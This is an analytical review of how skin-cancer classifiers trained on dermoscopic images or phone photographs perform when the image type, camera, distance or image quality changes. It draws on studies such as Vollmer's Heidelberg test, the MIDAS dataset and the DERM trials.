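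Vollmer and colleagues found that scores dropped on photographs for most diagnostic groups, benign and malignant alike, which explains why specificity rose while sensitivity fell. The program called fewer lesions of any kind malignant, rather than becoming better at recognising harmless ones. A plausible reason is that it learned to raise its score when it detected certain structures below the skin's surface, which glare hides in photographs. More than three quarters of its training images were benign, so it may default to a low score when it finds none of these structures.

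The AUROC measures only how well the program ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. Pairing each of the 195 malignant lesions with each of the 155 benign ones gives 30,225 pairs. The program ranked the benign lesion higher in about 4,050 of these pairs on dermoscopic images and about 6,650 on close-ups.

Basal cell carcinoma was the only malignant group whose scores were not markedly lower in close-ups, yet the program missed 13 of 35 there, compared with 1 in dermoscopic images. This pattern fits better with scores that became more scattered, so that some of these cancers fell far below the threshold while others stayed well above it. A uniform drop in scores would not produce it.

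Vollmer and colleagues tried a lower threshold, 0.310, on the close-ups. Sensitivity rose from 60.5 to 69.7 percent, still below the 88.2 percent for dermoscopic images, and specificity fell from 79.4 to 74.8 percent. They chose the threshold by Youden's method, which maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The paper describes no separate set of photographs for choosing it, so they almost certainly used the same 350 close-ups, and the gain on new photographs would probably be smaller.

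The choice still gives an upper limit, because no threshold on these close-ups produces a sum of sensitivity and specificity above 144.5 points. The classifier reached 157.2 points on the dermoscopic images at the standard threshold. Moving the threshold on the close-ups raised the sum from 139.9 to 144.5, which recovered only about a quarter of the difference between the two kinds of image.

A rough calculation can express the split in terms of sensitivity. It assumes that the scores of malignant and benign lesions, after a suitable rescaling, follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

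sensitivity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(specificity))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The first term is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations. For the close-ups, it is 1.41 × 0.77, or about 1.09. The second term places the threshold above the average benign score. At the close-ups' own specificity of 79.4 percent, the formula gives a sensitivity of 61 percent, which agrees with the 60.5 percent that Vollmer and colleagues measured.

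If the threshold for close-ups were set to match the program's 69 percent specificity on dermoscopic images, it would lie 0.50 standard deviations above the average benign score. By the formula, the program would then find Φ(1.09 − 0.50), or about 72 percent, of the cancers, compared with 88 percent on dermoscopic images. On this estimate, about 16 points of the 28-point loss come from worse ranking and about 12 from lowered scores.

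The drop in ranking performance still combines the effects of information missing from the close-up photographs and the mismatch between those photographs and the dermoscopic images used to train the model. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask doctors to judge the same close-ups, which would have helped separate the two effects.

### The effect among 1,000 lesions

More than half the lesions in the Heidelberg sample were malignant, a much higher share than a doctor or an app would see. The table applies the measured sensitivity and specificity to a hypothetical 1,000 submitted lesions, 20 of them cancers. Its last row uses the bell curve formula to estimate the results if the threshold were lowered until the program found as many cancers in close-ups as in dermoscopic images.

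| Image and threshold | Cancers found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Chance that a cleared lesion is cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic image, 0.5 | 18 | 304 | 1 in 290 |
| Close-up, 0.5 | 12 | 202 | 1 in 100 |
| Close-up, 0.310 | 14 | 247 | 1 in 120 |
| Close-up, lower still (estimate) | 18 | 526 | 1 in 190 |

If each lesion has a 1 in 50 chance of being cancer before the test, between 5 and 6 percent of the lesions the classifier flags would be cancers with either kind of image. A clear result on a dermoscopic image lowers the chance of cancer to roughly 1 in 290, while a clear result on a close-up photograph only halves it, to 1 in 100.

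Vollmer and colleagues suggest that close-ups, with their high specificity, may be effective for triaging clearly benign lesions. This is doubtful because sending people home safely depends mainly on sensitivity, since everyone whose cancer is missed is sent home. When specificity rises because scores are lower, more cancers end up in the cleared group, as the example shows.

The counts in the table do not predict screening results, because the study's lesions were harder to classify than those most people would submit. Doctors had biopsied or removed 127 of the 155 benign lesions. The benign lesions included 12 dysplastic naevi, 11 blue naevi and 5 Spitz naevi, all moles that can resemble melanoma. The program would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday moles with either kind of image. The mix of cancers was also unusual. More than half were melanomas and 17 percent belonged to the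 rare group, whereas basal cell carcinoma is much more common than melanoma in the collections of phone photographs and paired images described earlier. It is hard to predict how sensitivity would change with a more ordinary mix.

This program's results have varied between samples of the same kind of image. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists an earlier test on 100 dermoscopic images, in which Moleanalyzer pro had a sensitivity of 96.2 percent and a specificity of 68.8 percent. That sensitivity is 8 points higher than in the paired test, although the confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the two kinds of image is therefore a better guide than the result for either kind alone.

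### A dermoscopy-trained network that matched dermatologists on photographs

Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *A convolutional neural network trained with dermoscopic images performed on par*, trained a network on 12,378 public dermoscopic images and no ordinary photographs, then tested it on 100 close-up photographs that 145 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals had also judged. On average, the dermatologists correctly identified 89.4 percent of the melanomas and 64.4 percent of the naevi. At the same sensitivity, the network correctly identified 68.2 percent of the naevi. Attending physicians, the most sensitive group, correctly identified 92.8 percent of the melanomas and 57.7 percent of the naevi. At that sensitivity, the network correctly identified 61.1 percent of the naevi.

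This comparison shows how the network performs relative to doctors on photographs, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the network loses, because the network was given no dermoscopic images of the same lesions. Doctors also do worse without a dermatoscope, as Cochrane found, so a network could lose a great deal of accuracy on photographs and still equal them. The same caution applies to newer comparisons. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of 11 prospective studies, with more than 2,500 patients, in which AI and dermatologists were about equally accurate. That result applies to the studies' conditions and doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a different kind of image.

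The task was also narrower than in Heidelberg, because the 2019 test included only melanomas and naevi, and no basal cell carcinomas, benign blood vessel growths or metastases.

The images were probably easier too. For *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*, Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019) randomly drew 20 melanomas and 80 naevi from the 70 melanomas and 100 naevi in University of Groningen's *MED-NODE Database* (2015), whose photographs come from the archive of a Dutch university hospital. Pathology had confirmed the melanomas, but experts had declared the naevi benign without a biopsy. Moles that experts call benign from their appearance are likely to be easier to classify than moles that doctors felt they had to remove. In the Heidelberg sample, pathology had confirmed 56 of the 77 naevi.

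In the second half of the benchmark, 157 dermatologists judged 100 dermoscopic images of different lesions from those in the photographs. They flagged 74.1 percent of the melanomas and cleared 60.0 percent of the naevi, which was worse than their results with photographs. Brinker and colleagues attributed the difference to the images in each half, since many of the dermoscopic naevi had been biopsied because they were hard to tell from melanoma. If the selection of images can reverse the usual advantage of dermoscopy for doctors, it can also hide a classifier's loss of accuracy on photographs.

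The most important difference is how each study set the threshold. Brinker and colleagues compared the network with the doctors at the doctors' own sensitivity, using the threshold at which the network flags 89.4 percent of the melanomas. This is a fair way to compare two readers, but finding that threshold requires photographs with known diagnoses, and in normal use the developer has to fix it beforehand. If photographs had halved all the network's scores, the comparison would have given the same result. Vollmer and colleagues kept the program's standard threshold of 0.5, as a clinic would, so their results include the effect of lowered scores.

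Putting the two studies on one scale removes much of their apparent conflict. Counting only melanomas and naevi, Moleanalyzer pro flagged 64 percent of melanomas and cleared 87 percent of naevi in the close-ups. The bell curve formula can then estimate the share of naevi the program would clear if its sensitivity matched that of Brinker's doctors.

| Reader, at a sensitivity of 89.4% for melanoma | Naevi cleared |
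|---|---|
| 145 dermatologists, close-ups (Brinker and colleagues) | 64% |
| Network trained on dermoscopic images, same close-ups (Brinker and colleagues) | 68% |
| Moleanalyzer pro, Heidelberg close-ups (estimate) | about 60% |
| Moleanalyzer pro, Heidelberg dermoscopic images (estimate) | about 83% |

The estimates are crude because each starts from a single point on the curve and the lesions differ between studies. They still suggest that Moleanalyzer pro ranked melanomas and naevi in close-ups about as well as the dermatologists in the 2019 study did, even on harder naevi. A company could truthfully advertise this as dermatologist-level performance on photographs, but the program identified far more naevi as benign on dermoscopic images, and at its standard threshold it missed more than a third of the melanomas in the photographs.

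The 2019 result is also less precise than one might expect from the number of doctors, because it rests on 20 melanomas and each one changes sensitivity by 5 points. A reader who flags 18 of the 20 could plausibly have a true sensitivity of anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. About 60 percent of the participants were junior doctors training in dermatology, although experience made no significant difference to the results. Brinker and colleagues add that one melanoma for every 50 naevi would be more realistic than the one for every four they used.

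### Phone photographs and the limits of the sample

Only 39 of the 350 close-ups came from a phone, and professionals took those too. The paper reports a sensitivity of 65.2 percent and a specificity of 100 percent for the phone photographs, compared with 59.9 and 78.4 percent for the other close-ups. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that poorer images may push scores down, which would explain why the phone photographs produced no false alarms. But lower scores should also have reduced sensitivity on the phone photographs, and it was slightly higher.

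The specificity of 100 percent may be too high. The percentages and their confidence intervals match 15 of 23 cancers and 14 of 14 benign lesions, which adds up to 37 phone photographs instead of 39. Comparing these counts with the totals for the whole sample leaves two benign lesions unaccounted for, both of which the program called malignant. If they were phone photographs, the specificity would be 14 of 16, or 88 percent. In either case, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 45 to 81 percent, so the loss on phone photographs could be much larger or much smaller than on the other close-ups. The phone results don't show how well the program would do on pictures that patients take at home, in poor light or out of focus.

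Vollmer and colleagues also tested only one program, on a convenience sample of lesions from one clinic whose patients are mostly light-skinned. The program uses Inception_v4, an older network design, and they expect newer designs to perform better on unfamiliar images. They cropped the photographs, and an app that skips this step would probably lose more accuracy.

Three of the seven authors, Haenssle, Winkler and Stolz, declare honoraria or travel expenses from FotoFinder or from a group of companies that includes it. The main finding counts against using the company's program on photographs, but the paper's conclusion that non-specialist clinics need affordable digital dermatoscopes favors makers of dermoscopy equipment. The individual counts are consistent with the headline figures, and the size of the drop does not depend on the authors' interpretation, but a repeat by a team without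 such ties would be stronger evidence.

Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2026) also published the study in German, as *Domänenübergreifende diagnostische Genauigkeit eines DL‐CNN*. It reports the same 350 lesions and the same figures, so it is not a newer test, despite its title and date. Vollmer and colleagues also cite a comparison by Rios-Duarte and colleagues, on 119 paired cases, about the choice of training images.

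Larger paired collections now make it possible to repeat the Heidelberg test independently. *JI-ADF* describes the MILK10k pairs as coming from five centres. The collection has 360 melanomas, more than three times as many as the Heidelberg sample, and more than 50 times as many basal cell carcinomas, the cancer for which Moleanalyzer pro's misses rose most steeply. *JI-ADF* uses both pictures of a lesion together for diagnosis, which is a different task from giving a dermoscopy-trained classifier only the close-up.

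Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS* presents the MIDAS collection as the first public set of systematically paired dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs from patients enrolled prospectively, meaning as they came in for care. Researchers who work from old files can only use lesions that someone chose to photograph both ways, and those lesions may be unusually striking. Prospective enrolment reduces that problem, so a loss of accuracy measured on these patients would be a better guide to what a clinic should expect.

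## Does a classifier trained on photographs work on dermoscopy, and does training on both help?

Moleanalyzer pro's sensitivity was 28 points lower on photographs than on dermoscopic images of the same lesions, though it still ranked cancers above benign lesions far better than chance. One might expect the move from photographs to dermoscopy to go worse, because a classifier trained on detailed images might manage with poorer ones, whereas one trained only on photographs may be unable to interpret features such as a pigment network. The best dataset for checking this is MIDAS, for which Chiou and colleagues photographed the same lesions in three ways and ran four existing classifiers on the images.

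### How the MIDAS team took its images

Between August 2020 and April 2023, the team enrolled 796 patients, 734 at Stanford and 62 at the Cleveland Clinic, with 1,290 lesions in total. Most came through general dermatology clinics. Patients qualified if a dermatologist wanted to biopsy a lesion, or if a doctor had already picked one out in a remote consultation or from a photograph the patient had sent. Staff photographed each lesion without flash from 15 and 30 centimetres, using iPhones from the SE to the 12 Pro or other Apple devices such as the iPad mini, and also took a dermoscopic image. The photographs are therefore close to what a phone produces when a professional takes the picture.

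The main analysis covers the 1,046 lesions with a biopsy result, with about 1,050 images of each type. Of these lesions, 22 percent are naevi, 20 percent are basal cell carcinomas and 9 percent are melanomas. Half of the melanomas had not yet grown below the epidermis. About 17 percent of the patients had skin of types III to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I for very fair skin to VI for very dark skin.

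The analysis includes only biopsied lesions, so a dermatologist had found nearly every benign one suspicious. The Stanford dermatologists who ordered the biopsies saw the patients in person, unlike the classifiers, and recorded their diagnoses before the biopsies. Their first-choice diagnoses correctly classed 78.4 percent of the malignant lesions as malignant and 80.0 percent of the benign ones as benign.

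### Four classifiers on unfamiliar lesions

Two of the four classifiers, ADAE and the HCI model, were trained only on dermoscopic images. ADAE (All Data Are External) won ISIC's 2020 contest, which had 3,308 teams. It averages the scores of 90 networks, made by training 18 models five times each on different parts of the data, according to *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*. Four of the 18 models also use the patient's age and sex, the body site and the image size. ADAE gives a single score for melanoma. The HCI (human–computer interaction) model is a 34-layer network trained on HAM10000 to recognize seven diagnoses.

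ModelDerm was trained only on close-up photographs, a large share of them from South Korea, and covers 184 skin diseases. It first detects the lesion in the frame, then classifies it. DeepDerm was trained on both kinds of image, drawn from ISIC's dermoscopic archive, the Dermofit Library in Edinburgh and Stanford's own files. It sorts lesions into 836 categories, which are grouped as benign, malignant or non-neoplastic, meaning inflammation and other conditions that are not growths.

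Chiou and colleagues ran all four classifiers as published, with the original thresholds and no further training. The last column of the table gives each classifier's result in an earlier study on other patients.

| Classifier | Learned from | MIDAS images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | Dermoscopic images | Dermoscopic | 96.9% | 13.1% | Sensitivity 96.8%, AUROC 0.857 |
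| HCI | Dermoscopic images | Dermoscopic | 58.2% | 77.5% | Sensitivity 58.7%, specificity 93.3% |
| ModelDerm | Photographs | Photographs | 46.8% | 79.0% | Sensitivity 62.7%, specificity 90.0% |
| DeepDerm | Both | All three types | 28.0% | 84.1% | 72.1% correct among three categories |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the classifiers have different targets. ADAE looks only for melanoma, while the others look for any skin cancer. HCI and DeepDerm also count actinic keratosis as malignant, while the other two count it as benign. Each row can be compared with the same classifier's earlier result, and performance was consistently worse. ADAE's AUROC fell to 0.82, ModelDerm's fell from 0.86 to 0.68, and DeepDerm chose the correct category out of three for 43.3 percent of images.

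These losses occurred without a change in image type, since ModelDerm was trained on photographs and did badly on them. Only the paired images in MIDAS can show how much a change in image type adds to such a loss.

ModelDerm also shows that the effects of training images and training populations are hard to separate. It was right for 78 percent of lesions on skin types III to VI and 59 percent on types I and II. Most of that gap comes from a different mix of diagnoses, because the F1 score, which is less affected by the mix, differed much less (0.57 against 0.53). Chiou and colleagues suggest that the South Korean training data may explain the rest of the gap.

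### Fifteen centimetres, thirty centimetres and a dermatoscope

DeepDerm gives the clearest comparison because it was trained on both photographs and dermoscopic images, and the same lesions appear in all three sets of images. It flagged 17 percent of the malignant lesions in photographs from 30 centimetres, 30 percent in photographs from 15 centimetres and 37 percent in dermoscopic images. The 28.0 percent in the table is the average of the three.

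Sensitivity fell by 13 points when the camera was moved from 15 to 30 centimetres away, nearly twice the 7-point drop from photographing without a dermatoscope. This fits the earlier estimates, in which doubling the distance halves a lesion's width in pixels. ModelDerm also did better at 15 centimetres, but the difference was smaller, perhaps because its detector locates the lesion before the classifier processes it.

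The 13-point difference is too large to be due to chance. The set has roughly 500 malignant lesions by DeepDerm's definition, so the standard error of each figure is about 2 points. The 7-point gain from dermoscopy is less certain, and it overstates the improvement. DeepDerm's specificity dropped slightly on dermoscopic images and its overall accuracy barely changed, so part of the gain came from calling more lesions malignant, benign ones included.

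DeepDerm also performed poorly on all three kinds of image. Even on dermoscopic images it missed nearly two thirds of the cancers, and overall it flagged 28 percent of malignant lesions and 16 percent of benign ones as malignant. It usually classified the cancers it missed as inflammation. DeepDerm was trained on both photographs and dermoscopic images, but it still did poorly on lesions from a new clinic. Its results can't show whether training on both helped, because nobody trained a version on only one kind of image for comparison.

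### Why ADAE flagged almost everything

In the table, ADAE has a respectable AUROC of 0.82 but a specificity of 13.1 percent, partly because of how its makers set the threshold. They wanted it to catch more than 95 percent of melanomas, so they placed the threshold below the scores of nearly all the melanomas they had. The MIDAS percentages are consistent with ADAE flagging 94 of 97 melanoma images and clearing 124 of 949 other images, which leaves 825 false alarms.

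Some of that is expected at high sensitivity. Under the bell curve formula used earlier for Moleanalyzer pro, a classifier with ADAE's earlier AUROC of 0.857 and a sensitivity of 96.8 percent would have a specificity of about 37 percent. At an AUROC of 0.82 and the sensitivity measured in MIDAS, the estimate is about 28 percent. The lower AUROC thus accounts for about 9 points. The remaining 15 have to come from harmless lesions in MIDAS scoring higher than the formula predicts.

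One possible cause of the false alarms is the mix of lesions. ADAE is meant for dermatologists who already suspect melanoma and want a reason not to biopsy. MIDAS also includes basal cell carcinomas, keratoses and many other lesions, and a flagged basal cell carcinoma counts as a false alarm here even though the patient needs treatment. But when Chiou and colleagues kept only moles, melanomas and related growths, specificity rose only to 17.0 percent, or about 47 of 276 lesions. ADAE still flagged most of the moles, all of which had looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

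A second study of the same algorithm found a lower sensitivity and a much higher specificity than MIDAS did. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports a sensitivity of 92.2 percent and a specificity of 67.3 percent for ADAE, against 73.4 and 82.8 percent for the dermatologists who examined the same patients. The lower sensitivity explains only part of the higher specificity. If ADAE had ranked lesions only as well as it did in MIDAS, the formula would give a specificity of about 45 percent at that sensitivity. The lesions or the images in the second study must have been easier to classify, and a clinic that adopts ADAE cannot know in advance which study its results will resemble.

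A higher threshold would improve specificity in MIDAS. At 90 percent sensitivity, the formula gives a specificity of about 50 percent, but the true figure could well be lower, because the formula overestimated ADAE's specificity at the real threshold.

### Using both pictures of a lesion

DeepDerm was trained on both kinds of image but needs only one of them per lesion, so someone with only a phone could use it. Other classifiers trained on both need a photograph and a dermoscopic image of every lesion, so they can't be used without a dermatoscope.

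In 2019, Tschandl and colleagues trained one network on close-ups and another on dermoscopic images of skin cancers with little pigment, then merged their outputs. Chiou and colleagues similarly blended ADAE's score for the dermoscopic image with ModelDerm's scores for the two photographs, but only for moles and melanomas. Two fixed blends each classified 75 percent of lesions correctly, compared with 37 percent for ADAE alone and 74 percent for ModelDerm alone.

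That is weak evidence of progress over ADAE, because the group holds 276 benign lesions and 93 melanomas, and a program that called every lesion benign would also be right for 75 percent. The blends' higher accuracy came with lower sensitivity. A third version, which learned from data how much weight to give each score, reached an AUROC of 0.86, an accuracy of 82 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. If its test lesions had the same mix as the whole group, those figures imply that it caught only about 40 percent of the melanomas. The confidence interval for its AUROC, 0.76 to 0.94, easily includes ADAE's 0.82 on the wider set of lesions.

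For a more direct comparison, Rios-Duarte and colleagues trained three networks in 2024, one on photographs, one on dermoscopic images and one on pairs. On 119 paired cases, their AUROCs were 0.661, 0.869 and 0.822, respectively. The design suggests that each network was tested on the kind of image it had trained on. If so, the difference of 0.208 between the first two shows how much more a network can get out of dermoscopic images than out of photographs, and doesn't measure transfer. If all three were instead tested on dermoscopic images, the 0.661 would measure how well photograph training transfers to them.

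Pairing photographs with dermoscopic images showed no benefit over dermoscopy alone. With 119 cases, an AUROC near 0.85 is uncertain by several hundredths, so the difference between 0.822 and 0.869 may be due to chance.

The largest and most recent comparison of this sort, published by Anriot and colleagues in June 2026, used 1,117 cases from an online test platform for dermoscopy. Each case had at least one close-up photograph, one dermoscopic image, and details of the patient and the lesion's history. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the collection deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of everyday practice. The 652 physicians each judged random sets of 100 cases, while the AI models judged all 1,117, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation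 AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts*.

| Reader | Correct among nine diagnostic categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image, photograph and patient data | 66.3% |
| First-generation network | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a foundation model, a large network that first learns from a broad collection of images and then adapts to particular tasks. The version given both photographs and dermoscopic images got about 66 more of the 1,117 cases wrong than the version given only dermoscopic images. This difference of 5.9 percentage points is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adding a photograph doesn't remove any information from the dermoscopic image, and a perfect classifier would ignore an input that didn't help, so the extra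 errors probably come from how this version learned to use the photographs.

The patient data may be as responsible for this result as the photographs. A network can learn that a certain age and body site usually mean a certain diagnosis at the clinics that supplied its training cases, then apply that rule to patients for whom it is false. Anriot and colleagues added the photographs and the patient data together, so we cannot separate their effects. Their result does show that adding inputs does not reliably improve a classifier, which agrees with Rios-Duarte's result on pairs.

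PanDerm's 72.2 percent does not reflect training on dermoscopy alone, because the model had already been trained on many photographs. The label "image-only" describes what the model received in the test. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PanDerm's first round of training used more than 2 million images from 11 institutions. The preprint, *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology* (2024), lists four types of image: total-body photographs, close-ups, dermoscopic images and microscope slides. The photographs may have helped PanDerm beat the older network by more than 15 points, but PanDerm also has a newer design and much more training data, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

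The accuracy across nine categories also doesn't measure how many cancers were missed. In classifying lesions as benign or malignant, the image-only model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, attributes the lead to specificity, since the AI models correctly identified 94 to 97 percent of benign lesions as benign. Together, these figures imply that the image-only model had a sensitivity of only 67 to 70 percent, so it missed close to a third of the malignant lesions. The physicians missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

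### Does transfer run only one way?

To test whether dermoscopy training transfers to photographs but photograph training does not transfer to dermoscopy, researchers would have to train the same network twice, once on dermoscopic images and once on photographs of the same lesions. They would then test both versions on both kinds of image. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence for the idea comes from separate results, each from a different classifier.

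Vollmer and colleagues measured a loss in performance when classifiers trained on dermoscopic images were tested on photographs. ModelDerm, which was trained on photographs, did worse on the dermoscopic images in MIDAS than on photographs of the same lesions.

ModelDerm did worse on dermoscopic images than on photographs, although dermoscopic images are more informative. Missing information can hardly explain the loss, apart from what the dermatoscope hides about the surface and the surrounding skin. Almost all of the loss must come from the mismatch between training and test images. The network could not use structures it had never seen, and the unfamiliar magnified, glare-free view probably misled it as well. This supports the expected asymmetry.

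The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes from one photograph-trained classifier that already performed poorly on the photographs in MIDAS. The classifier also relies on a lesion detector, which can itself fail on unfamiliar kinds of images. Chiou and colleagues excluded the 98 of 3,162 images in which the detector found no lesion. A classifier that does worse on dermoscopic images than on photographs can still keep some of its ranking ability, as Moleanalyzer pro did when moving from dermoscopic images to photographs.

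For someone with only a phone, the more important question is whether a classifier trained on dermoscopic images or one trained on photographs works better on photographs, and the asymmetry does not answer it. Moleanalyzer pro, which was trained on dermoscopic images, had the highest AUROC, 0.780 on close-ups, compared with 0.68 for ModelDerm on the MIDAS photographs and 0.661 for the photograph network of Rios-Duarte and colleagues. But the three sets of lesions have little in common, and Moleanalyzer pro had the advantage of a very large training set. Classifiers trained on photographs should do better once they have enough good photographs to learn from, but no result here shows that they have reached that point.

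The data for the missing experiment now exist. The Stanford part of MIDAS is public through Stanford AIMI, and ISIC's MILK10k collection pairs close-ups with dermoscopic images of pigmented and unpigmented lesions, covering 48 diagnoses. A team could train the same network design once on the MILK10k close-ups and once on the matching dermoscopic images, then test both versions on the three MIDAS pictures of every lesion. Both versions would be trained on the same lesions and tested on the same lesions, so any difference between them would come from the kind of training image.

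## How much do lighting, focus and the camera itself matter?

Chiou and colleagues photographed the same lesions from 15 and 30 centimetres, so only the distance changed. Few researchers have tested other conditions so cleanly. The best evidence is on the camera, because staff in two British trials photographed the same lesions with three devices, though the results cover only pictures taken through a dermoscopic lens. There is much less evidence on lighting. Researchers have counted how often it is poor in patients' pictures, but those counts don't show how much accuracy a classifier loses.

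### Three cameras on the same lesions

Phillips, Marsden and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma*, ran a trial at seven UK hospitals with 514 patients who each had at least one suspicious pigmented lesion awaiting biopsy. Staff took dermoscopic images with an iPhone 6s, a Samsung Galaxy S6 and a digital single-lens reflex camera, so the phone results apply to smartphone dermoscopy, not to plain phone photographs. An algorithm called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), trained on dermoscopic images, scored each image for melanoma.

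| Camera, with dermoscopic lens | AUROC, biopsied lesions (95% interval) | AUROC, all lesions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 6s | 0.901 (0.863–0.940) | 0.958 (0.941–0.976) |
| Galaxy S6 | 0.858 (0.810–0.907) | 0.938 (0.914–0.962) |
| Single-lens reflex | 0.869 (0.808–0.930) | 0.918 (0.875–0.961) |

The iPhone's AUROC is sometimes given as 0.918, which is the reflex camera's figure. According to the journal's correction, *Error in Key Points* (2019), the paper's summary box originally printed the reflex camera's AUROC next to the iPhone's specificity.

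The iPhone had the highest AUROC in both columns, but the other two cameras swapped places, and the intervals overlap. The largest gap between cameras was 4.3 points. Adding the unbiopsied control lesions raised every camera's AUROC by more than that, so the choice of lesions affected the result more than the choice of camera.

Missing or unusable images and the use of trial images for training weaken the comparison between cameras. Of 1,550 images, 849 were missing or unsuitable for analysis, and Phillips and colleagues used another 286 to train the algorithm, which leaves about 415. If the missing and unsuitable images were of different lesions for different cameras, the three AUROCs do not cover quite the same cases. Training on the 286 images may also have adapted DERM to these cameras, a benefit that a clinic with a different phone could not count on.

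Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, tested a later version of DERM that also covers squamous and basal cell carcinoma. Some of them work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM. At four UK hospital trusts, staff photographed 611 suspicious lesions with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10, with and without a clip-on DermLite DL1 lens. DERM scored only the images taken through the lens. In the main analysis, 96.7 percent of the lesions had an image from all three phones, so the phones were compared on almost the same lesions.

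| | iPhone 6S | iPhone 11 | Galaxy S10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, squamous cell carcinoma | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.849 |
| AUROC, basal cell carcinoma | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.872 |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 95.7% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| Other lesions cleared | 41.6% | 45.0% | 54.5% |

The AUROCs are for biopsied lesions. The two iPhones' values are swapped between the paper's text and its results table, but for these cancers they differ by less than half a point, so the mix-up hardly matters.

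The choice of phone made little difference to how well DERM ranked the lesions, but it often changed the diagnosis. DERM gave the same label to both iPhones' pictures of a lesion 72.9 percent of the time. Agreement between the Samsung and an iPhone was lower, at 60.3 or 61.7 percent depending on the iPhone.

The way DERM chooses a label helps to explain this. It gives each condition a score, and the scores add up to one. It returns the most serious condition whose score passes that condition's threshold. If the threshold for melanoma were 0.10, a lesion that scored 0.11 on one phone and 0.09 on another would be labelled a suspected melanoma only on the first.

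Random flips like these would cancel out over many lesions, but some of the changes ran in one direction. DERM cleared 13 percentage points more of the non-malignant lesions on the Samsung than on the iPhone 6S, or about 40 fewer false alarms among some 320 lesions, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. DERM also labelled 19 of 22 atypical lesions "atypical" or worse on the iPhone 6S, compared with 13 of 22 on the iPhone 11 and 8 of 21 on the Samsung. This suggests that the Samsung's pictures lowered the scores for serious conditions, much as close-ups lowered Moleanalyzer pro's scores. Marsden and colleagues suggest setting thresholds separately for each device.

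Like Vollmer and colleagues, they did not report taking a second picture of each lesion in the same way, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between shots.

In an older comparison, described in the literature review *Store-and-Forward Teledermatology for Assessing Skin Cancer in 2023*, Dahlén Gyllencreutz and colleagues found no clear difference in quality between dermoscopic images that primary care staff took with an iPhone 4 and images that dermatologists took with a Canon reflex camera. One dermatologist rated 1.7 percent of the phone images and 1.2 percent of the Canon images as poor, and a second rated 4.7 and 3.5 percent as poor. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The Samsung results suggest, though, that a picture that looks fine to a dermatologist can still shift a network's scores.

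The lighting is nearly constant in all these comparisons because the dermoscopic lens has its own lamp and fixes the distance to the skin. A plain phone photograph depends on the room's light and the phone's colour processing, so differences between phones could be larger without the lens.

### Overall quality in the Danish study

Doctors often grade an image as poor, fair or good without separating blur from bad light or bad framing. Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models*, used such grades to see how accuracy changes with quality. Their test set contains 569 Danish images of suspicious lesions. General practitioners from 50 practices took them with an iPhone 6 and a handyscope, a clip-on dermoscopic lens, after an hour's training. They took overview, close-up and dermoscopic images. The paper does not specify which type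 the networks scored, but it was probably the dermoscopic images, since two of the three networks were trained only on that type.

The three networks had the same design. One was trained on 25,331 ISIC images taken with many different devices, which Oloruntoba and colleagues call non-standardised. The other two were trained on images from MoleMap, a New Zealand company that takes all its images with one camera system. One of these was trained on 177,475 images and the other on 25,331, matched to the ISIC set by diagnosis.

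Three raters graded the quality of the Danish images, and a grade counted when at least two agreed. The table shows each network's AUROC with its 95 percent interval.

| Training images | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many devices, 25,331 | 0.591 (0.389–0.778) | 0.757 (0.670–0.835) | 0.794 (0.741–0.844) |
| One device, 25,331 | 0.735 (0.578–0.873) | 0.795 (0.721–0.861) | 0.864 (0.820–0.909) |
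| One device, 177,475 | 0.742 (0.602–0.864) | 0.847 (0.792–0.879) | 0.886 (0.817–0.909) |

All three networks improved with each step in quality, but the intervals for poor images are wide. For the many-device network, the interval runs from below chance to a respectable 0.778. According to the 2023 review, each reviewer of the original 600 Danish images rated about 10 percent as poor, so the poor group probably has fewer than 60 images. If cancers were as common in that group as in the rest of the set, about 16 of the images would be malignant. A standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.76 for a group of that size, close to the published one.

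For each of the three networks, the gap between poor and good images is 1.6 to 2 times its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. The agreement among the networks adds little, because they were all tested on the same few poor images. If those images happened to be unusual, all three results would be affected.

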